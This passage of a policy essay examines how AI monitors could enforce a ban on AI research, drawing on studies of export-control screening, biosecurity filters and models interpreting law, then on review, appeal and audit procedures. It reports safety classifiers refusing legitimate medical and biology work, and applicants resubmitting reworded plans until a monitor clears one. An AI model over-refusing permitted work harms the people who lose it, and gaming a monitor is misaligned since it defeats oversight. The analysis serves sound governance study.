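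Free inquiry is a much stronger objection to banning the theory paper than to banning the mathematics agent, because banning the paper suppresses an argument, whereas banning the agent stops people from building a machine, which governments regulate all the time. A legislature that wanted to respect this difference could ban building and testing certain systems but require only confidential review before publication for theory, though it would have to accept that some dangerous ideas will get out.

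## What an AI monitor can decide and what it should refer to people

The enforcer of a ban on AI research could receive tens of thousands of projects a year, far more than expert panels could read promptly. An AI monitor could read them all. For each project, it would read the research plan, and perhaps the code and the records of computing jobs, then answer the questions in the enforcer's written test one at a time. It would then classify the project and give reasons, citing the passages behind each answer. If it was too uncertain to classify a project, it would refer the case to a person.

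A monitor could probably establish from the hospital group's code that the training method changes how any neural network learns and uses nothing specific to chest scans. It could estimate whether the saving in computation would carry over to larger models, though with a wide margin of error. It could also decide whether halving the computation is a "dramatic" reduction, but it would be inventing the rule, because nobody has settled what the word covers.

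Nobody has tried such a monitor on a research ban. The nearest evidence comes from export control, biosecurity, experiments on legal interpretation, and the filters that AI companies put on their own models.

### Trials on research projects

The closest trial took place at the University of Liverpool. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues gave two models descriptions of 50 publicly funded British research projects, asked whether export controls applied, and compared the answers with those of a university compliance officer. GPT-4o agreed with the officer about 73 percent of the time, and giving it the full UK control list made no real difference. Agreement rose to 86 percent when the researchers replaced the open question with a sequence of yes-or-no questions modeled on the university's procedure, from whether anything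 leaves the country to whether an exemption applies.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 43 clear cases, 16 of them controlled, with seven ambiguous cases left out. If so, GPT-4o caught 14 of the 16 controlled cases and wrongly flagged four of the other 27. That would be accurate enough to help a compliance office, but a miss rate of one in eight is far too high for a ban whose supporters fear a single miss. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

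*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a small test of Claude Opus 4.8 on American export classifications. The model identified an Nvidia circuit board from a photograph alone, and it combined the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations. But it sometimes relied on hints in the question, and the test had too few examples to establish an error rate. Human review of AI answers can save work if people see only the cases that the model refers, plus a sample of the rest. IAPS argues that such review saves nothing because checking a classification takes as much work as producing one, but this is true only if a person checks every answer.

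In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,713 preprints (papers posted before peer review) for dual-use biology. A keyword filter kept 2,361. GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent against 17 criteria and flagged 232. If the older papers were similar, the process would flag about 1 percent of all preprints, few enough for human specialists to review. But people did not check the results at scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 should have been flagged.

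Sharma and colleagues also had the model score every paper three times, shuffling the order of the criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the model's agreement with itself ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The model was fairly consistent on whether a paper concerned a dangerous pathogen (0.78) but much less so on transmission (0.55). A researcher whose project was judged on transmission might therefore get a different answer if the model scored it again.

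### When the wording of the question changes

A monitor that interprets a ban should give the same answer however an official phrases the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models and 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a car's navigation system counts as an "accessory". The researchers phrased each dispute in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer every time. The researchers warn of "prompt shopping", which means rephrasing a question until the model gives the answer you want.

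That result overstates the problem today. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and people would also be confused by some of the questions, such as whether they disagree that somebody is not covered. Purushothama and colleagues describe a later study in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason before answering, was fairly robust to rewording, though its answers still matched those of ordinary readers poorly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that leading models got 97 to 99 percent of law school admission questions right whatever instructions came with them. But a monitor interpreting the word "dramatically" has no answer key like the one for those questions.

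Different models also interpret the same rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models. They then asked five models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models generally disagreed less when the researchers told all five to follow the same approach to interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly.

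Without such instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average. They leaned most strongly on a few rules, including one to "minimize existential risks for humanity", which is also the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. An enforcer that gives a monitor only the text of the ban should therefore expect it to stop more research than the legislature intended. To avoid this, the enforcer can write the settled reading into the monitor's instructions.

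Polling several models does not reveal whether a text is clear. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same answers from a Thai bar exam. On the contested parts, two examiners read the question one way and the third read it another way. None of the models reproduced the third examiner's reading. An enforcer that polled those models would conclude that the question had one reasonable answer, despite the disagreement among the examiners. In an American court case described in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a judge asked a model whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". The model gave an unqualified yes or an unqualified no, depending on the prompt.

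### How often safety filters block legitimate researchers

AI companies already run something like a monitor on a huge scale. Their *safety classifiers* are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs for dangerous content and block what they catch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it knew the biology classifier would stop many legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

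Refusals made Fable 5 much less useful to medical users. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused 17.4 percent of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest a diagnosis for a patient with a rare disease. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, refused almost none of the exam questions and none of the rare-disease requests. Fable 5's refusals were also inconsistent, since it answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, and refused a third. These tests predate Anthropic's retuning of the classifier, so they don't measure its current performance.

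Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that strict filters provide less safety than they seem to. They wrote 61 legitimate tasks based on published biology and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard, then ran them on 16 combinations of models and software. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, mainly because the companies' filters reacted to alarming vocabulary before the model had examined the task.

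Wintermute and colleagues hope that models will do better if they can reason about the biology, but their early results are mixed. In ordinary use, GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4 percent of the legitimate tasks, while the filter blocked another 40 percent. When the researchers asked models to judge whether each task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 percent. But in one setup GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20 percent of the legitimate tasks. Telling it to look for danger may have made it refuse more often without making it much better at distinguishing hazardous tasks from legitimate ones.

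Other systems show that a screen can be more selective. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and concluded that a model can refuse more dangerous queries without refusing more ordinary biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for genetic designs that can allow, flag or refuse. It wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of 605 benign genes but refused none of 288 legitimate research items. The option to flag let the screen act on weak evidence of danger without stopping anyone's work.

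Programmers and AI researchers have made similar complaints. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected to limits on Fable 5 that affected their work and that the company had not clearly disclosed to them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained of losing access "in an under the table fashion". A company may choose how to run its product, but a public enforcer should always tell researchers when its monitor has intervened, because they can't contest a decision they don't know about.

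### Letting vetted researchers through

Companies have partly repaired the damage by treating some customers differently. OpenAI offers vetted organizations wider use of its main models if they provide information about themselves and their planned work, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it concedes that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some beneficial research, and it considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI's specialized biology model has two tiers with different safeguards, and the company decides which tier an organization qualifies for.

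Schemes that vet users work like export rules that restrict who can receive a product. They make sense when the main danger is that the wrong person will get help, because a university with a biosafety committee is less likely to misuse a protocol than an anonymous customer. They help less with a ban on a kind of research, because the danger may come from people who read a vetted laboratory's paper. They also favor institutions with compliance staff over independent researchers. An enforcer could reasonably give vetted laboratories faster reviews and a person to call, but it should judge their projects by the same test as everyone else's.

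### Errors that people are less likely to make

A human reviewer who misunderstands a clause gets only their own cases wrong, while a monitor with the same misunderstanding gets every similar case wrong across the country at once. Replacing the monitor can have the same effect. Refusals of rare-disease cases went from none to nearly all with one new release and its filter, although no medical authority had decided anything about rare diseases. An enforcer should rerun a fixed set of past cases whenever it changes the model, and hold back the new version until somebody has explained each difference in the results.

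Another problem is that a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which cases it should refer to people. Alotaibi and colleagues had both models rate their confidence on ambiguous projects. GPT-4o's average stayed between 82 and 92 percent, while Llama's moved between 65 and 80 percent. GPT-4o's consistently high confidence on cases that an expert calls ambiguous looks more like overconfidence than the better calibration the researchers saw in it. Going by these averages, if the university had sent every answer below 82 percent confidence to a person, it would have referred Llama's answers but not GPT-4o's.

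The Liverpool researchers also changed one foreign partner in a project without changing the science. Both models classified the project as controlled when the partner was a Saudi university and as uncontrolled when it was a Dutch one. A partner's country can matter in export law, but a ban on superintelligence research should apply to the same method wherever its inventors live. An enforcer can easily test for this by swapping names and countries in old applications and counting how many classifications change.

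A monitor also can't assess what applicants don't disclose, such as an experiment left out of the plan or important details missing from an abstract. Reading code and computing records directly would help, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying and verifying computing workloads as unsolved problems. People who review documents can miss the same omissions, but they can phone a colleague or visit the laboratory.

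Finally, applicants can learn what passes. Suppose a monitor wrongly clears 5 percent of the possible descriptions of a banned project, and each submission is independent. An applicant who submits 20 versions has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). Honest applicants will also revise their plans, so the enforcer shouldn't treat every resubmission as a trick. It can link all versions of a project, send the third or fourth to a person, and make each clearance valid only for the work described in the plan.

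### What a monitor does better

Some of these weaknesses also bring advantages. Because a monitor repeats its errors, an enforcer that finds one can correct it and recheck every past case overnight. Two laboratories with identical plans are more likely to get the same answer from one monitor than from two committees. A monitor can also read a long code base in minutes, and researchers don't have to wait for a panel's next monthly meeting.

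An AI monitor could also inspect secrets without revealing them to people. A company that would never let a rival country's inspectors read its training code, because they would remember what they read, might accept a monitor that runs on its own premises and sends out only a classification and a short reason. Both sides would need to examine the monitor beforehand and agree on how much detail a reason may contain.

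A monitor can record its reasons in every case, which few committees do. But a good explanation doesn't prove that the reasons produced the decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model went through the steps of the court's legal test in nearly every case, yet its accuracy mostly reflected which outcome was more common. An enforcer can test whether a reason affected the decision by changing the fact it cites. If the monitor's stated reason for banning a project is that its method works on all kinds of data, but it still bans a version that works only on X-rays, that reason didn't decide the case.

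### Deciding only the clearer cases

In *selective classification*, a model decides only the cases where its confidence score is above a cutoff and refers the rest. The share it decides is its *coverage*. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage and should lower the error rate among the cases the model decides, if its scores are higher when it is right.

Suppose 10,000 projects arrive in a year and the ban covers 20 of them. The monitor may clear projects but not ban them. It refers the rest to people, who review them without making mistakes. Each review costs $10,000 and each miss $10 million, as in the earlier examples. The other figures are also invented.

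| Score needed to clear a project | Cleared by the monitor | Referred to people | Covered projects cleared | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1 | $40 million |
| High | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2 | $30 million |
| Moderate | 9,800 | 200 | 6 | $62 million |
| Any | 10,000 | 0 | 20 | $200 million |

The second cutoff has the lowest total cost. Moving from the first cutoff to the second saves $20 million in reviews and adds one miss, while moving from the second to the third saves only $8 million more and adds four misses. Accuracy would be a poor basis for choosing a cutoff, because violations are so rare that a monitor that clears everything, as in the last row, is still correct 99.8 percent of the time.

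The enforcer has to find these numbers by testing the monitor on many cases with known answers, because the monitor's stated confidence may be unreliable. *BioFirewall* refused none of 288 legitimate items, but this shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that it wrongly refuses no more than about 1 percent of such items. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, its developers would need about 3,000 items without an error. Examples of projects the ban covers are even harder to collect when nobody has enforced the ban, so the first cutoff should be strict, and the enforcer should relax it only as evidence builds up.

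Referrals can also increase for reasons other than the difficulty of the cases. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) criticizes plain refusal rates for not distinguishing careful intervention from blanket restriction. An enforcer should likewise count the projects that the monitor refers after reading them separately from those that a keyword filter stops beforehand. Otherwise, the effects of a crude filter could be mistaken for caution by the monitor.

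### Human reviewers are inconsistent too

The case for relying more on AI is that human reviewers can also be inconsistent. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), human experts assessed 24 papers on how microbes cause cancer. Their agreement with each other on multiple-choice questions was only 0.34, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for GPT-4.1's agreement with itself on the same scale. The comparison is loose, because different people should disagree more than one model does with itself, and with only three experts per question, a single answer can change the figure a lot. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a panel would classify the same project the same way twice.

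Human review is also slow. IAPS cites an April 2026 survey in which exporters reported growing delays and less transparency at the US export control agency. If AI systems do more of the research, they may propose and finish experiments before a committee can meet to review them. A slow enforcer must then either delay lawful work for months or approve it unread. An official who approves one of the monitor's recommendations every 30 seconds has no time to judge the research.

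This is a good argument for letting monitors handle facts and routine cases, where human review mostly adds delay. It is weaker for questions of meaning, such as whether a halving is "dramatic". Once an authority has published a figure, a monitor can apply it more consistently than a panel would. The Liverpool trial is consistent with this, since GPT-4o improved when people had already turned the rules into definite questions.

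### Which powers to give the monitor

The monitor should be allowed to clear projects whose scores pass a tested cutoff, unless the case raises an open question about what the ban means. Most research has nothing to do with the ban, and making people approve it would use up the time they need for harder cases. People should also check a random sample of the cleared projects, because applicants will rarely complain about being wrongly cleared.

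The AI monitor should be free to flag any project, as long as it gives its reasons. Most flags will be false alarms when violations are rare, so a flag should not by itself stop the work or count against the researcher later.

The monitor should have the power to pause a project when a person's decision would come too late, for example if a team is about to publish a method or start a large training run. The pause should end automatically after perhaps three working days unless a named official renews it and explains why. The tuberculosis laboratories whose grants NIH suspended had no such protection. Automatic expiry could let a dangerous project resume just because the office was busy. Having an official on call would reduce that risk, and is a much smaller burden than stopping laboratories for months.

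The monitor should not have the power to ban. A wrongful ban can end a project and damage careers, and a monitor that repeated an error could do this to hundreds of groups before anyone noticed. The best case for an exception is a numerical limit. If a legislature has prohibited training runs above 10^24 operations and reliable records show that a run would exceed it, the monitor could refuse the run automatically because there is nothing left to interpret. Even then, the developer should be able to have a person check the measurement quickly.

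Questions about what the ban's terms mean should go to a body that has to answer for its decisions, such as a court, a minister or a board that the legislature can question and replace. A ruling that halving the computation is "dramatic" applies to every later project with a similar reduction, so it works like legislation. If a monitor makes that ruling, the law may change when a supplier updates its model, and an AI enforcer that pursues its goal too strongly could widen the ban one case at a time. A future model might well interpret statutes better than most officials. In that case, the board can ask it to draft a ruling, then adopt the draft as the board's own.

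The monitor can help find these questions by classifying each project under both a narrow and a broad reading of the ban, much as He and colleagues did to measure which way their models leaned. If both readings give the same result, the choice between them doesn't affect that project. For the hospital's method, a narrow reading might require a tenfold saving, while a broad one might cover any saving that a large developer would pay for. The method would then be allowed under the narrow reading and banned under the broad one, even if the monitor were certain of every fact. In that case, the monitor should ask the board whether a halving is enough for the ban to apply, and report how many other pending projects depend on the answer.

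## Reviewing, appealing and auditing decisions

A board may rule that halving the computation counts as a "dramatic" reduction. Someone then has to decide whether the hospital group's method halves it, and the group may dispute the finding. The July 2026 American policy on pathogen research has an unusually detailed procedure for such cases. It applies only to federal funding, but a wider ban could use the same steps.

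### From attestation to recommendation

Under the United States Government policy, a project that might be dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) goes through five stages:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project is or might be DGOF, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might be, the researcher and the institution's review entity write a first analysis of risks and benefits. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated official also certifies every application the institution submits.
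3. The funding agency checks the attestations for all proposals it may fund and looks for projects that researchers failed to identify. If a project might be DGOF, the agency asks for a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
4. A single independent third-party body reviews these documents and sends the agency a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

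Each reviewer in this chain probably knows less about the experiment than the previous one, but also has less to gain from it. This order makes sense because the people who know the most have to write down what they know before anyone more detached judges the project.

The third-party body is only partly independent, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It can only make recommendations. It also offers a faster review, meant to take no more than 30 days, for projects that respond to a declared emergency or are critical to national security. Only the head of an agency or that person's representative can request this review, after consulting two senior White House officials, so a laboratory cannot request it even if it is about to lose its staff.

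The U.S. Congress has considered a stronger body. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, and a Senate committee sent the bill to the full chamber in September 2025. GAO describes the bill and a companion bill as creating an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk projects. Such a board could stop an agency from funding a dangerous project that the agency favored. But legislators can more easily question an agency head about a bad decision. A reasonable compromise would let the agency overrule the board only in writing, with reasons that an auditor can read.

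### Whether the new procedure is working yet

The third-party body was due by 18 October 2026. One section of the policy sets a deadline of 17 November for the agencies' guidance, and another sets it at 16 January 2027. NIH used the earlier date in its notice to researchers, and CIDRAP reported that implementation would come in mid-November.

Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance and did not mention the review body. Its newest item was dated 16 November, a day before the earlier deadline, so it doesn't show whether NIH published on time.

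New proposals may have to wait even if the body and the guidance are now in place. Universities have until 16 January to set up their review entities, and they must have written procedures before they can send an agency any proposal that might be DGOF. If the guidance arrived on time, the people making the first judgments have about 60 days to turn it into local rules.

### Why the penalties encourage over-reporting

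A researcher or institution that breaks the rules may lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties can apply to a "failure to recognize and report" unexpected DGOF as well as to lies. Officials may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal funds. Reporting a doubtful project costs it $50,000 in paperwork and delay. If the project really is covered, reporting it also means losing the project, which is worth $500,000 to the laboratory. If the laboratory keeps quiet, officials catch a quarter of wrong attestations and impose the full five-year penalty of $5 million. With *q* as the probability that the project is covered, the expected losses are:

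- reporting: $50,000 + $500,000 × *q*
- keeping quiet: 0.25 × $5 million × *q*, or $1.25 million × *q*

Reporting is cheaper once *q* exceeds about 7 percent, so most projects reported near that level will be harmless. If officials caught only 5 percent of wrong attestations, not reporting would cost $250,000 × *q*, and a purely self-interested laboratory would never report. The same penalty can therefore produce too many reports or too few, depending on how often officials check.

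The university has more to lose. If it receives $200 million a year, a five-year exclusion would cost it $1 billion. Officials are unlikely to impose one over a single mistaken form, but if they did so in even 1 percent of the cases they caught, the university would want its researchers to report any project with more than a 2.5 percent chance of being covered. Its certifying official will probably push for review in doubtful cases, whatever the researcher thinks.

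Over-reporting slows everyone down because all the reports go to one body. Suppose that body can finish 500 reviews a year and receives 600. After a year it has a backlog of 100, which is more than ten weeks of work. After two years, a new proposal waits about 21 weeks before its review starts, so the body can't meet the 90-day target.

Recipients of federal money must also confirm that complying with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and an insider who reports the fraud can share in the recovery. An honest mistake isn't fraud, but in a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant's actual beliefs matter even when the rule is ambiguous. A researcher who thought a project was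 covered therefore could not safely attest that it wasn't and rely on a lawyer to find a convenient reading afterwards.

The agencies could reduce over-reporting by promising not to punish a wrong attestation if the researcher disclosed all the relevant facts and recorded a plausible reason at the time. They would keep the heavy penalties for people who hid something. Some researchers would then take less care, so a modest penalty for carelessness would still help. A five-year exclusion would be hard to justify for misreading a standard that leaves "substantial risk" undefined, even though the United States Government describes the policy as replacing several "complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard".

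### Advance rulings and escalation in export control

Under US export rules, a company that is unsure how the rules apply can ask before it acts. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the system, will classify an item on request, nominally within 14 days. It also gives *advisory opinions* on whether a particular transaction needs a licence or is likely to get one, nominally within 30 days. An opinion does not commit BIS to issuing the licence, and the reliability of both kinds of answer depends on the facts the company supplies.

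The biology policy has no equivalent. Agencies must answer institutions' questions about implementation, but the policy does not guarantee that researchers can rely on the answers. A binding *advance ruling* would help with the incentive problem, because a laboratory with a 7 percent doubt could ask a short question instead of preparing a full report or taking a chance. The enforcer should honor its ruling as long as the project stays as described, and keep a record of the questions so that nobody can keep rewording one until it passes.

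Export control also has a procedure for disagreements between officials. Commerce sends most licence applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under an executive order from 1995, each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up a ladder:

| Level | Who decides | How |
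|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | A chair from the Commerce Department | After hearing the others, without needing a majority |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the departments | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries | Majority vote |
| President | The President | Personally |

A department that loses at one level has five days to appeal to the next. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the department's head must sign the second. This keeps trivial disputes from being appealed, because a technical officer must first persuade a busy superior that the case is worth pursuing. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, not counting some delays, such as the time an exporter takes to supply missing information.

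The ladder lets officials object to a decision they think is too lenient. The biology policy lets intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies share information with the third-party body, but it doesn't let them take a disagreement any higher. An enforcer of an AI research ban could let any member of a review panel refer a clearance upwards if the member signs a written reason.

### Who can appeal, and about what

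Exporters can't use the ladder themselves. If BIS intends to deny a licence, it must tell the exporter, who normally has 20 days to respond and can appeal a denial to a senior Commerce official.

The biology policy sets out no appeal process. General grant rules usually let a recipient object when an agency ends an award because the recipient broke its terms, but that does not help an applicant whose project the agency classifies as DGOF before awarding any money. The government can fairly reply that nobody has a right to a grant, but that reply would not work for a ban that made the research illegal whoever paid for it.

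Even a good appeal process mostly corrects wrongful bans, because researchers complain about those but nobody complains about being wrongly cleared. If an enforcer makes 15 wrongful bans and three wrongful clearances in a year, appeals might reverse ten of the bans but none of the clearances. If each reversal also becomes a precedent, the ban will slowly cover less research. The enforcer therefore also needs either colleagues who can challenge a clearance or auditors who look for wrongful ones.

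An appeal should go to different people depending on what the dispute is about. Suppose a panel bans the hospital's method because it expects the saving to hold up in large models. The group then tests the method on three sizes of model and finds that the saving falls from 50 percent to 15 percent as the models get larger. This is new factual evidence, so the original panel can reconsider quickly, and a fresh panel can hear the case if the first upholds the ban. If the group instead accepts the 50 percent figure but denies that it is "dramatic", the dispute is about the meaning of the ban, so the appeal should go to the board that interprets it rather than to a fresh panel of engineers. The board's ruling should apply to everyone with a similar method.

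### Whether work continues while a case is pending

Under the biology policy, a proposal gets no money until the review ends. Researchers should halt a project that is already under way if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", which is a low threshold. The 90-day target covers proposals under consideration for funding, and the policy sets no separate deadline for deciding whether a halted project may resume.

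The argument for pausing work while a case is pending is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, as when a virus escapes or thousands of people download a method. Letting the work continue also rewards a researcher for prolonging the case, since the experiment may be finished before anyone rules on it.

A pause does the enforcer almost no harm, so the enforcer has little reason to end it quickly. NIH's June 2025 notice, which the University of Maine quotes on its research compliance page, suspended projects "at least until implementation of the new policy" and gave no date. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the affected projects include antibody research with no direct connection to the pathogen. The pause on such work lasted nearly 18 months, with no obvious danger to justify it.

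The choice depends on the harm that could happen *during the wait*, which may be much smaller than the harm the project could eventually do. Let *H* be the expected harm if a covered project continues until the decision, and *D* the cost of delaying a lawful one. With *p* as the probability that the ban covers the project, pausing is better when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

If a 90-day pause costs a laboratory $3,000 a day, *D* is $270,000. With a 10 percent chance that the project is covered, pausing is worthwhile only if *H* is above $2.43 million.

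*H* is close to zero while the hospital group runs more experiments on chest scans and keeps the code private, but it rises sharply on the day the group publishes. The enforcer should therefore let the experiments continue and pause only the publication. Similarly, a tuberculosis laboratory could keep its existing cultures alive and analyze old data, but hold off on making new resistant strains. Partial pauses take more supervision than a complete stop, and some laboratories will cheat, but they are still much better than closing a whole project over one doubtful step.

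An enforcer also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Overdue cases should go automatically to a named senior official, who must decide them within days or extend the pause with written reasons. Delays would then put the most pressure on the people who can hire more reviewers. In export control, a department that doesn't respond in time is treated as consenting. That would be dangerous under a research ban, because a backlog would clear projects that nobody had read. Treating silence as a refusal would be unfair to researchers, whose projects would be blocked because the enforcer lacked staff.

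When an exporter appeals a decision by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the decision normally stays in force unless the official hearing the appeal suspends it. A research ban could apply the same rule to steps that can't be undone and let the rest of the project resume during the appeal.

### Measuring consistency with blind second reviews

An enforcer can test whether its decisions depend on who makes them by giving a sample of files to a second panel that doesn't know what the first one decided. Suppose two panels review the same 100 flagged projects:

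| | Second panel bans | Second panel clears |
|---|---|---|
| First panel bans | 4 | 6 |
| First panel clears | 6 | 84 |

The panels agree on 88 projects, which sounds impressive. But each panel clears 90 percent of the projects, so they would often agree even if they drew their decisions from a hat. By chance, both would clear 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and both would ban 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82 percent. *Agreement beyond chance* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the panels actually achieve:

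(88 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.33

Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. A score of 0.33 is half the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. In this example, of the 16 projects that at least one panel wanted to ban, both panels wanted to ban only four. The decision on the other 12 depended on which panel reviewed them. Kappa tends to be low when one outcome is rare, so the enforcer should publish the whole table along with the score.

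The second panel should record its answer to each question in the test as well as its final decision. The enforcer can then compare the two panels' answers to see whether they disagree about the facts or about what the ban means. In 2025, NIH's specialists and leaders produced different lists of suspect projects, but they had asked different questions, so the difference is weak evidence of how consistently either group would apply the same question.

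The biology policy allows something similar. The White House science office and other agencies "may periodically review a subset of studies" to see whether funding agencies apply the policy consistently. To learn much, they would have to send the same proposals to several agencies without revealing the earlier decisions. Fifty old proposals would be enough to expose a large disagreement, and the exercise would be a small burden compared with a single mistaken suspension.

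Two panels can agree and both be wrong, so the enforcer should mix some files with known answers, such as invented plans that clearly break the ban, into the files that panels review. These *planted cases* show how often reviewers miss an obvious violation, though reviewers may miss subtle ones more often.

### Estimating misses by checking cleared projects

To estimate how many projects covered by the ban it has mistakenly cleared, an enforcer has to re-examine some of the projects it cleared. If auditors check 300 of these at random and find no violations, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of picking 300 projects without a violation would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If the enforcer cleared 10,000 projects, as many as about 100 violations could remain.

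After *n* checks that find no violations, the highest plausible violation rate is about 3/*n*. One violation among the first 300 checks would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent, or 160 projects.

These limits hold only if the auditors recognize every violation they see. If they catch only half of the planted cases, the limit after 300 clean checks doubles to 2 percent.

Under the biology policy, the third-party body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, but it doesn't have to audit any. If a large agency received 10,000 negative attestations and the body found nothing wrong in 2,500 of them, about ten misses could plausibly remain, a rate of 0.1 percent. If a small agency received 400 and the body found nothing wrong in 100, about ten misses could also remain, but the rate would be 2.5 percent. A fixed percentage therefore gives much weaker assurance about small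 agencies, and a minimum number of checks for each agency would be better.

Random checks are good for measuring the miss rate but poor at finding individual misses. If three violations are hidden among 10,000 cleared projects, 300 random checks have only about a 9 percent chance of finding any. Auditors will find more by concentrating on projects that narrowly passed, changed direction halfway or drew a complaint from a colleague. But they must not treat the results as typical of all cleared projects. If they find ten violations among 200 suspicious projects, they have learned that suspicion is a useful guide, but not that 5 percent of all cleared projects are illegal. An enforcer needs both kinds of audit and should report their results separately.

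The third-party body can sensibly check researchers' attestations because it didn't make them, but someone else should also check the body's own clearances. The policy makes the agencies' attestation records available to two White House offices, but it does not require anyone to audit the body's decisions.

### Publishing the results

GAO found in January 2026 that federal health agencies do not publish much of the information outsiders need to judge their reviews. The agencies release some counts, such as how many restricted experiments with the most dangerous pathogens they approved or denied. But they have not regularly published the outcomes of their other risk reviews, the steps they took to reduce risk or the number of higher-risk projects they supported. They had given much of this information to other parts of the government, including in a December 2024 report to the President's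 homeland security adviser.

Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they don't publish such information because nobody requires them to. They also said the agency had never denied funding or approval to a pathogen project because of its risks. Its scientists may propose only safe work, or its reviewers may approve everything, but nobody outside the agency can tell which without seeing the underlying decisions.

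GAO considers transparency a key element of effective oversight where harmful events are unlikely but could have far-reaching effects. It argues that publishing this information would better assure the public, Congress and scientists that the department has procedures to manage the risks. Published decisions would also show researchers how reviewers had treated similar projects, so they would have less reason to report everything. Critics and supporters of a ban could use the decisions to argue about actual cases.

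The best argument against publishing is that a detailed explanation of why an experiment is dangerous may help somebody do it. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited security risks and proprietary information as reasons for caution, although they supported releasing general information. Reports can also identify people even when they omit names. Only four projects were referred under the 2017 framework, so specialists could probably guess whose they were, and a scientist linked to a project labelled dangerous might face threats. In an AI research ban, publishing the exact features that led reviewers to ban a training method could reveal the method itself.

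These objections to sharing details hardly apply to totals. Officials at two of the four agencies told GAO that they supported sharing totals, such as how many proposals they had reviewed and how many they had turned down because of risk. GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services publish key information on its reviews. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised transparency once the new policy was in place.

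Under that policy, the third-party body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. The reports will cover projects that researchers or agencies sent to the body, but not the far larger number that they decided didn't need review. Agencies also don't have to publish the cases in which they ignored the body's advice. NIH has gone further at the local level and now requires universities to post the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings.

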